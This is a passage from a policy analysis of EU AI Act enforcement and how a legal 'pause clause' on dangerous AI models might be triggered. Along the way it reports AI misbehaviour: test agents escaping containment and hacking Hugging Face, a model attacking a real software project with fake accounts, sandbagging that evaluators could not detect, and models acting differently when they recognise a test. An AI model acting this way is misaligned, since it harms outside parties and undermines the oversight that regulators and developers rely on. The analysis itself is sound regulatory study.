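If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, whether or not it suspects a breach. *Article 92* lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code. Sioli's office lacked this power in May, when it was still waiting to see Mythos.

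The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out the details of access to a company's AI model for testing. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. Access may extend to the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves), the computers that run it, and everything the company's own employees can reach. The Commission may also tell the company to switch off any logging that would record the tests.

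CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, opposed these provisions in draft, calling the access "clearly disproportionate". It wanted officials to test models through an ordinary programming interface wherever possible, and warned that switching off logs could put a provider in breach of its cybersecurity duties. Uuk (2026) defended the draft for the Future of Life Institute in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*. He cited the evaluator METR, which had tested OpenAI's o3 model and admitted that its set-up could not reliably catch the model underperforming on purpose.

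The final text keeps the long list of access methods but requires the access to suit the aims of the evaluation. It also limits the logging rule to what is needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the tests. Uuk has the stronger argument about depth of access, because an authority that sees only a model's answers may miss the ability it is looking for. CCIA Europe's point about logs is harder to dismiss, because a company that cannot see who is using its most dangerous model has a security problem, even if the user is the Commission.

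After these steps come the measures that could amount to a pause. The European Commission's *Article 93* text lets the Commission, "where necessary and appropriate", request a provider to do any of the following:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the general duties on documentation, copyright and training data, and the duty of non-EU providers to appoint a representative;
- mitigate a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it;
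- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The wording does not make clear whether the Commission can request the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a dangerous model when its provider has complied with the Act. The compliance item does not mention Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk, so the Commission has to evaluate a model before it can get the company to fix such a risk. Restriction, withdrawal and recall have no such condition, so the Commission could argue that it may request them whenever they are necessary and appropriate, even without a breach. A provider that has complied could reply that there is nothing to enforce, because the Act's preamble, as reproduced on the unofficial site Springlex, lists withdrawal among the ways to enforce compliance with obligations. The power dates only from August, and no court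 is known to have chosen between the two readings.

If, during talks with the AI Office, a provider offers binding commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can accept them by decision and declare the matter closed.

### What a "request" means

A request for a measure under Article 93 of the AI Act is in effect an instruction backed by a penalty. A provider that declines risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* text lists this refusal separately from breaches of the Act's other rules.

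However, the only penalty is a fine. Neither article lets officials disconnect a model or block access to it. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €600 million, and a company that expects to earn more than that by keeping its model on sale could decide to pay. The cap is less than a third of the cap in EU competition law.

Fining a provider also takes time. The Commission has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. The July regulation gives the provider at least 21 days to answer, up from 14 in the draft but less than the four weeks that CCIA Europe wanted. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The request is usually delayed too, because the Act gives model providers the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance regulation, including at least ten working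 days to respond before an authority acts, unless the matter is too urgent to wait.

A daily penalty would put more pressure on a company that refuses to comply. Both the Act and the July regulation mention periodic penalty payments, but neither specifies when the Commission may impose them on a model provider or how high they may go. Uuk pointed out this gap in April and asked the Commission to fill it, but the final regulation does not. The EU's laws on online platforms, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, have explicit rules on such payments.

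Most large providers would probably obey anyway. Their European customers would not want to build on a model under a withdrawal request, and they have to deal with the Commission on many other matters. The Commission is counting on cooperation. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. This is sensible for routine inspections, but in an emergency a provider can use the dialogue to delay.

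### An emergency order with a weak legal basis

Article 5(3) of the July regulation is much closer to a pause clause. It says the Commission may order interim measures by decision, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. There must also be a prima facie infringement, meaning that the evidence so far points to a breach of the Act, though the Commission has not yet proved one.

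This is an order, and EU decisions bind the companies they address. But CCIA Europe argued in April that the Commission had no right to give itself this power. An implementing regulation can set out how to carry out a law but cannot add to it. The association said the AI Act and the market surveillance regulation allow interim measures only against AI systems, so the Commission should have deleted the provision. If the provision stayed, the association wanted a right to be heard and evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk. The Commission kept the power without adding either safeguard.

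The objection has some force. The AI Act authorises the Commission to make detailed rules for evaluating models and for the proceedings that lead to fines, but stopping a release falls under neither. Even the July regulation's preamble refers only to requesting measures before proceedings open, not ordering them.

The Commission can cite as precedent *Camera Care*, a 1980 case in which the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases although the legislation did not mention them. The Court reasoned that the Commission's power to end an infringement would be ineffective if a company could do irreparable damage before the final decision. The measures had to be temporary and were allowed only in urgent cases with a prima facie infringement. Article 5(3) follows this model closely, except that it sets no time limit. One weakness in the comparison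 is that competition law already let the Commission order a company to end an infringement, whereas the AI Act lets it request a withdrawal.

Uuk welcomed the power as an application of the precautionary principle, which allows protective measures before anyone has fully proved a serious risk, but he found it too narrow. He asked the Commission to confirm that it covered models already on sale and to let it be used after formal proceedings had begun. Investigations of complex models take long, and a danger may become clear only halfway through. The final text still limits interim measures to the period before proceedings open. It can be read to cover models already on sale, because "making available" includes every supply of a model, not just the first.

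A further problem is that Article 101 does not include disobeying an interim measure in its list of conduct that can lead to a fine. If a company defied the order, the Commission could prove the underlying infringement and fine the company for that, or repeat the order as an Article 93 request and fine the company for refusing, but either would take too long in an emergency.

A pause clause in the Act itself would be useful even if it only repeated Article 5(3), because Parliament and the Council can give the Commission a power that it may not be able to give itself, and they can attach a fine to it. The bigger limit is that the Commission's fastest tool requires an apparent infringement. The Commission can't use it against a company that has followed every rule, even if the company's model turns out to be dangerous in a way nobody expected.

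### Dangerous systems that obey the law

The Act does deal with this situation for AI systems, as opposed to models, and its general approach is to look for a breach first. Under the European Commission's *Article 79* text, when a national market surveillance authority has good reason to think a system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, it checks whether the system complies with the Act. If it doesn't, the authority tells the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authority can ban or restrict the system on its national market.

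If neither the Commission nor another country's authority objects to a national measure within three months, the measure counts as justified, and authorities in other countries must take suitable restrictive measures of their own. For practices that the Act bans, the period is 30 days. If there is an objection, the Commission must decide under Article 81 whether the measure is justified. The procedure covers high-risk systems, banned ones, and those that present a risk and break the transparency rules, according to the preamble as reproduced by Springlex. Article 80 closes a loophole by letting an authority examine a system that its provider has classified as not high-risk (Springlex's *Article 80 Procedure for dealing with AI systems*).

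Article 82 goes further because it applies even when the provider has broken no rule. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide which emergency patients to treat first. The system has passed every required check, but doctors find that it keeps ranking one rare, deadly condition too low. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 82*, the authority must still require the provider to take "all appropriate measures" to remove the risk from every copy in the EU. The article does not name withdrawal, but that may be the only measure that works if the provider cannot repair the system.

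The EU has already accepted that complying with the law does not entitle a company to keep selling something dangerous. Drafters of a pause clause can cite this if a company complains that it would be unfair to halt a model that meets every legal requirement. As a safeguard, Article 82 requires the national authority to report its findings at once, and the Commission to consult the company and decide whether the measure was justified.

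The power is much narrower than a pause clause would need to be. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the AI Omnibus has postponed the duties for those. Stand-alone systems have until 2 December 2027 and systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Until then, an authority will find it hard to say what a compliant high-risk system is. The article also does not cover general-purpose models, so it would not have helped with Mythos.

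The Omnibus gave the AI Office a more direct role. Under the European Commission's *Article 75* text, the Office alone now supervises most AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, as is the case with ChatGPT. It also has sole supervision of AI systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities still supervise some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, policing and the courts. Before the AI Office bans or recalls a system, it must tell the national authority for that market. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the Office to step in, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

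For these systems, the AI Office can inspect premises and impose periodic penalties, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. This gives the Office stronger means of enforcement against an application than against the model inside it, even when the danger comes from the model. Going after ChatGPT as a product to deal with a problem in the model works only if the product breaks a rule for AI systems or falls into the high-risk category, and a general chatbot often does neither.

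### The companies' own promises to stop

On paper, the Code of Practice goes further than the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to develop, release or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must first reduce the risks and assess them again, and where necessary hold back, restrict or withdraw the model. Because the promise covers development and internal use, it comes closer to a pause on training than anything in Articles 90 to 93.

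The company makes the first decision about whether the risk is acceptable, which determines whether training continues in the near term. It writes its own criteria into a safety framework, applies them to its model and reports the result to the AI Office. The Office can question the reasoning and can still find that the company has failed in its legal duty to mitigate systemic risks.

The European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed the Code. In return, they get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* explains. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. A company that leaves the Code must still meet its duties under the Act, but it is no longer bound by its promise to stop.

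*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks that twelve AI companies had published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. It used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and gave a quotation and an explanation for each score. Under its benchmark, a company should say in advance how much protection each level of danger requires, and commit to pausing development or deployment if it cannot provide that protection.

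Overall scores were low, ranging from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could have avoided much of the weakness by following practices already used in the industry.

These figures measure whole frameworks, not just the promise to pause. The promises themselves were vaguely worded. Most companies said they "may consider" pausing or would do so "as appropriate", and it was unclear who would make the final decision or could veto it. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and a promise to stop at unacceptable risk means little if a company has not said what it considers unacceptable. Several also measured their risk against that of competitors, which could lead the whole industry to relax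 its standards.

Stelling and colleagues assessed companies' documents rather than their conduct, and a company can behave better than its documents require, as Anthropic did when it limited access to Mythos. The benchmark is also demanding, since nuclear power and aviation have had decades to develop their methods. The vagueness is still a serious problem for the AI Office, because officials can't hold a company to its framework unless the commitments are specific enough to show that the company broke one. The companies may have tightened their wording since December 2025, but the study found that some revisions had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification.

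### Before release and behind closed doors

Press accounts differ on what the Commission can do before a model is released. When the enforcement powers took effect in August, Stan (2026) wrote in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission could evaluate models before release. Two months later, Euronews (2026) asked in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* whether the Act even covers models that escape from a test environment.

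The text supports a narrower power than Stan describes. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market. Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* defines a provider as someone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market. The Commission's powers to demand information, access and withdrawal all apply to providers. A company may be the provider of its older models, but it can argue that it is not yet the provider of a new model it has not released.

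The AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development before release, and Article 2(6) also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. The preamble, as quoted in *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024), says the definition of a general-purpose model should not cover models used only for "research, development and prototyping activities" before they reach the market. The Act's duties apply once the company releases the model.

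Some provisions apply before a model is launched. The duty to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk can arise before training ends. According to the preamble, providers should also test such models before their first release. The Commission's power under Article 5(3) to order that a model not be made available suggests that it need not always wait for the launch to act.

These provisions let the Commission learn about a model in training and discuss it with the company. The Commission can also order the company to hold the model back if a release in Europe is close, the case is urgent and there are signs of an infringement, though there are doubts about this power. It has no clear right to inspect a model that the company doesn't plan to release in Europe, and no power to stop a training run. A company with a launch date has good reason to cooperate early, since the Commission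 can demand full access as soon as the model is on sale.

The text is less clear about models that a company uses only internally. According to the preamble, the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A laboratory that uses an unreleased model to write most of the code for its next commercial one could call this an internal process. The Commission could answer that the work is essential to a product, and that the model's systemic risk brings it under the Act in any case. Neither side could be confident of winning, because the preamble guides how courts read the articles but cannot override them.

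Even if the Commission won, it could do little to stop the internal use. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* defines "making available on the market" as supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. If a company supplies the model to nobody, there is nothing to withdraw from the market. The Commission could at most evaluate the model and request measures to mitigate its risks. The blocking power Amodei proposes for the United States would cover internal use.

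Another gap is that the law measures systemic risk against the abilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises every time a better model appears. A hacking skill that alarmed the Commission in spring 2026 may be ordinary by 2028. A cheap model with the same skill could then fall outside the systemic-risk duties, although it would be just as useful to criminals and available to many more of them. The presumption based on computing power would cover some of these models, but not one that a company had trained more efficiently. In the May debate, the French MEP Leila Chaibi worried that open models of this kind could appear within six to twelve months, including from China. A recall also cannot retrieve the copies people have downloaded once a company has published a model's weights.

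The Act also does not cover military uses, as the Spanish MEP José Cepeda pointed out in the same debate. Each measure under Article 93 applies to a particular provider and a particular model. If the danger came from the pace of AI development as a whole, the Commission would have to build a separate case against every company.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The attack, which Amodei cited in September, involved several of these gaps. It happened a few weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, so the Commission could not use them or issue an emergency order.

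If the same thing happened now, the legal response would depend first on whether the agents were running on a model that OpenAI had already released. If so, the Commission could demand information, evaluate the model, request better safeguards and ask OpenAI to withdraw it. If there were signs that OpenAI had neglected its duties on risk or cybersecurity, the Commission could also issue an emergency order.

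If the model was unreleased, OpenAI could rely on the Act's exemption for testing. That exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the break-in at Hugging Face took place in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. OpenAI did not plan for its agents to break in, so a court might well find that the definition does not apply. The company would then have more protection after an accidental escape than after a planned trial, which legislators can hardly have wanted.

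The duty to report serious incidents has a similar weakness, because the Act defines them by their results, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure. Under a narrow reading, a company would not have to report an escape that did as little damage as this one, even though such an escape is one of the best warnings an authority could get.

Withdrawal would also have been the wrong remedy, because taking a product off the European market would not have stopped agents that caused trouble during a test. The useful order would have been to suspend tests of that kind until the company could show that it could contain its agents. The Commission might achieve part of this by requesting risk mitigation for a released model, but it would need to complete an evaluation first, and it has no clear power over an unreleased model. This is the most concrete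 case so far for a new clause, which would need to cover testing and internal use but would not need to halt AI development in general.

The Commission has begun by questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. By October it had opened inquiries into both companies after agents from each hacked outside organisations, Euronews reported. In November it followed up by asking both how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how they had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk, who summarises these questions in his newsletter, does not say whether they are formal requests under Article 91, which matters because the Act sets fines for misleading answers to formal requests.

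As of 24 November the Commission was still gathering information, and the newsletter reports no evaluation, restriction or fine. Henna Virkkunen expected such incidents to recur and noted that they often cross borders. Civil society groups were pressing the Commission to use its stronger powers if the answers were inadequate. A fine for what happened in July would face the objection that the Commission could not yet impose fines. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that a company had left the same weaknesses in place after 2 August.

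## Deciding what evidence should trigger a pause

The main argument for a pause clause is that AI changes faster than law. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. With a pause clause, legislators would set the conditions for a pause in advance, so in an emergency officials would only have to decide whether those conditions were met. But legislators would have to write the conditions without knowing what the next dangerous ability will be.

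### Five years against four months

Rising scores on ARC-AGI-3 are one sign of the technical pace. The test consists of unfamiliar computer games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve every game. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, launched it on 25 March 2026. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that every leading AI system scored below 1 per cent at launch, with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 highest at 0.50 per cent. At the start of May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was still at 0.43 per cent (ARC Prize, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). Four months later, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 70.3 per cent in November (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

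The designers of the ARC-AGI-3 test had expected AI systems to need more moves than people even when they solved a game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer moves than the typical human player on 96 per cent of levels. These scores come from puzzles with fixed rules and clear goals and don't measure danger, but they show how badly experts can misjudge what AI systems will be able to do.

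A second sign is that pretraining loss has begun to fall faster. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before the later stages of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed figures OpenAI had published for 13 of its models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

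The acceleration may not last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the graph shows one company catching up. But there is also evidence beyond OpenAI's figures. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

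The EU can also legislate quickly. Parliament adopted the AI Omnibus in June 2026, about seven months after the Commission proposed it, though Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls its changes more cosmetic than real. Even at that speed, a law proposed on the day ARC-AGI-3 was launched would not have been adopted before GPT-6 Astra arrived.

The comparison has a limit, because legislators don't need a new law for every new ability. The Act's definition of systemic risk, for example, was broad enough to cover Mythos. The difference in speed is a reason to establish a general power to pause before a danger appears, with conditions that officials can update quickly. Those conditions could be based on training compute, measured capability, serious incidents or expert judgement, but each of these can fail.

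### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for estimating it is to multiply the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would need about 10^25 operations, which is the systemic-risk threshold in the European Commission's *Article 51* text.

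Compute has a great advantage as a trigger because a company must plan its computing budget before training begins. The other three kinds of evidence require a model that at least partly exists. A compute trigger could therefore apply to the training of an unreleased model, where the Commission's present powers are weakest.

The same amount of compute produces more capable models every year, as companies improve their methods and data. If a model needs 10^25 operations today and efficiency triples each year, a new model could match its abilities in two years with a ninth as many operations, or about 1.1 × 10^24, which is far below the threshold.

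Threefold is an old estimate, from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also arrives at about threefold, but from the falling price of running models rather than training them. For training, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. Other estimates fall on both sides:

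- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16-fold to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025. It counts the least compute that anyone has needed to match an existing level of ability.
- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds only about 1.6-fold, with the training data and the size of the model held fixed.

Much of the disagreement is about what to count. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better model design made it 3.7 times more efficient, so an estimate that holds data fixed leaves out most of the gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found that some improvements save much more compute in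 large training runs than in small ones, so a laboratory with a small budget may not benefit from the full rate of progress.

For a drafter, the uncertainty is as important as the best guess:

| Efficiency gain per year | Source of the rate | Operations needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting point | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach, with data and model size fixed | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^24 |
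| 3-fold | Trend from 2012 to 2023 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 10^24 | 10^23 |
| 50-fold | Top of Epoch AI's range | 2 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^21 |

If the compute needed for a given ability fell tenfold each year, legislators would have to divide the threshold by 100 within two years to keep covering models with that ability. The new threshold would be lower than the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, so the rule would also cover many harmless, inefficiently trained models.

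In practice, the political pressure has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher one to spare local firms, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April the Commission still had not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

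Critics are right that the threshold includes too many models that have become ordinary and that it will increasingly miss efficient models that are dangerous. Raising or lowering it makes one of these problems worse.

Companies can also get around a compute limit by training a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with about 3 per cent of its training compute, according to Epoch AI. Unless the law also counts the large model's training compute, the small one can stay under the limit. Splitting the training into stages would not work, because the Act counts the cumulative total.

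A company can also apply the compute after training, when people use the model. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes models that keep improving as they get more computing power for a task, well beyond the most they used on any task in training. A count of training operations includes none of this later compute.

For these reasons, high compute is better grounds for examining a model than for pausing it. A mistaken examination takes a few weeks of testing, while a mistaken pause can make a company lose its product. If passing the compute threshold led only to a test, legislators could set it fairly low and accept many false alarms.

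### Measured capability

Tests of what a model can do measure the danger more directly. A clause could, for instance, let the authority order a pause if a model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. This condition would still be meaningful no matter how efficient training became.

A test result depends heavily on how testers run the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard set-up, in which the model chooses which notes to carry forward. It scored 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own software for managing its memory. On the standard set-up with reasoning effort set to "low", it scored only 17.5 per cent. If a law set the trigger at 80 per cent, the model would have met it with OpenAI's software but not on the standard set-up.

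Testers should therefore use the best set-up available to the people they are worried about, which may be expensive. If a model finds more software flaws with every extra €10,000 of computing power, a test that stops at €10,000 is weak evidence of what a government with €10 million could do. Tillman expects this to make testing for dangerous abilities much harder. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at the evaluator METR likewise conclude that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure.

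OpenAI has proposed a single measure that would avoid the need to choose tasks. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits on pretraining loss and other measurements, which developers would promise not to pass until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. This resembles a pause trigger, although only the companies' own commitment would bind them.

Loss is easy to measure and requires no guess about which ability will be dangerous, but it leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, yet scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz,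 2026) finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A trigger that relied on loss would have missed most of the progress in those years, including reasoning models.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees several drawbacks in using it as a limit (Kaplan 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Companies would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which makes it harder to align a model with what people want. They could also use the wait to find better training methods and then advance quickly once the limit was lifted.

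A company could even make its loss look worse than it is. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the deliberately silly example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but would have an infinite measured loss. Auditors would notice that trick, though perhaps not a subtler one. They still support the proposal, with a competent third party checking the figures, because they think an imperfect limit is better than none and can be improved. Their argument works for a voluntary standard that companies can revise quickly, but it is weaker for a law, because a company facing a pause would have a strong incentive to find a subtler trick and defend it in court.

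Models also often suspect they are being tested. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated safety audits, it found signs in 43 per cent of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. For three earlier models, the figure was 32 to 36 per cent. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic does not say how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A regulator would need to know both before relying on an audit that found no problems.

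Researchers at METR compared 19 tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as intended, with 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looked fake or the task looked like a trap. This weakens alignment tests most, since a model can behave well for the length of a test. Capability tests are somewhat more reliable because a model cannot fake a skill it lacks. It could still hide one it has, so a high score is stronger evidence than a low one. A clause should let the authority act on a failed safety test without treating a pass as proof that the model is safe.

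### Serious incidents

An incident trigger relies on something that has already happened. Nobody has to predict what a model might do, and companies will find it harder to call the danger imaginary. But the first serious incident may be the one the clause was supposed to prevent, so the trigger has to include near misses.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had such a near miss in July 2026. In a hacking exercise, it had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, as was normal for these tests, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code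 to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

A trigger covering any unauthorised action against outsiders would have applied to this incident, but one requiring damage would not. Legislators would have to decide whether such incidents should trigger a pause. The case for including them is strong, because the model tried to do something seriously harmful and the outcome depended partly on luck. However, the test ran without protections that ordinary users cannot switch off, so the incident is better evidence of the model's tendencies than of the risk from the product on sale.

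Anthropic might have argued that the model thought it was playing a game. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the scenario in simulation and found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated. But its reasons were invalid, and it frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and they advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A pause clause should follow this advice, because otherwise companies could dismiss almost any incident in a test.

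AISI published its first report on 4 August, and the fuller investigations followed on 23 October. If officials had needed to understand the cause before acting, they would have waited almost three months. Establishing that an incident happened should therefore be enough to trigger a pause, and the explanation can inform what the authority does next.

The Regulatory Review proposes a more mechanical version, in which legislators would have to revise the law once reported incidents passed a number set in it. A fixed number is predictable, but it works better as a trigger for reviewing the law than for a pause, because a model with a billion users will produce more incidents than one with a thousand, even if it is safer, and a single escape from a laboratory may matter more than a hundred minor failures.

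Companies also control much of the reporting. If a report can lead to a pause, a company has a reason to describe an incident as a software bug, or to avoid looking hard for incidents. The clause could reduce this problem by making concealment itself a ground for a pause, and by letting victims and testers outside the company report directly. AISI, for example, had no product to protect when it found the July incident in its own tests.

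### Expert judgement

Independent experts can weigh all of this evidence together and respond to dangers that legislators did not list. The AI Act already uses a limited form of this expert judgment in the Scientific Panel's qualified alerts. But experts may disagree, and a company cannot know in advance what will persuade them.

Reviewers can expect ambiguous evidence and limits on disclosure even with unusually good access, such as METR had at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain about how to combine it. Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative,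 saying the details could help other developers.

Redacting the experts' evidence would be a serious problem for a pause order, because outsiders could not check the reasoning and a court would have to review the order using evidence the public could not see. Redaction also gives the company some control over how convincing the experts look. A pause clause should guarantee the authority and the courts full access to the evidence under confidentiality rules, and require the experts to publish enough of their reasons for others to challenge them.

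Companies might still try to influence the choice of experts or overwhelm them with favourable studies, and a vague standard makes that easier. With a standard like "serious danger", experts can end up arguing about what the words mean. A more specific question, such as "could this model help a novice carry out a major cyberattack?", lets them focus on the evidence.

The four kinds of evidence work best in combination. A company whose model crossed a compute threshold would have to submit it for testing. Experts would then assess the danger after a failed test or a serious incident, and only their assessment could support an order to pause. Incidents would have to count at any level of compute, because an efficient model may never reach the threshold. This process would take time, so in urgent cases the experts would need to be able to give a provisional answer within days.

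### When a pause is worth its cost

Even a good test gives false alarms, and their number depends on how rare dangerous models are. Nobody knows the true figures, but suppose for illustration that 5 per cent of new frontier models pose a serious danger, and that a test catches 80 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe ones.

If 50 of 1,000 models were dangerous, the test would flag 40 of them and 95 of the 950 safe ones. About 30 per cent of the flagged models (40 of 135) would be dangerous, so most flags would be mistaken even though the test is fairly accurate.

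A 30 per cent chance can still justify a pause. The order is worth its cost when

chance of danger × share of the harm that the pause prevents × size of the harm > cost of the delay.

If a pause would prevent half of the harm, a flagged model meets this condition when the possible harm is about seven times the cost of the delay. For a delay that costs €1 billion, the harm would have to exceed roughly €6.8 billion. The table shows how the answer changes with the evidence, on the same assumption that a pause prevents half of the harm:

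| Evidence about the model | Chance of serious danger | Harm needed, as a multiple of the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 5% | 40 |
| Model passes the test | 1.2% | 173 |
| Model fails the test | 30% | 7 |
| Model fails a test that catches only 40% of dangerous models | 17% | 12 |
| Model fails two independent tests of the original quality | 77% | 2.6 |

The last row is a good argument for testing twice. After a first failure, a pause just long enough for another test is much less disruptive than a long one, and it greatly improves the decision about whether to continue. But the 77 per cent figure holds only if the two tests' errors are independent. A model that can recognise one artificial environment can probably recognise another, so a second test of the same design may add little.

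The fourth row shows the effect of models that hide their abilities. The test catches fewer dangerous models, which makes both a flag and a pass less informative. The chance that a model that passes is dangerous rises from 1.2 to 3.4 per cent.

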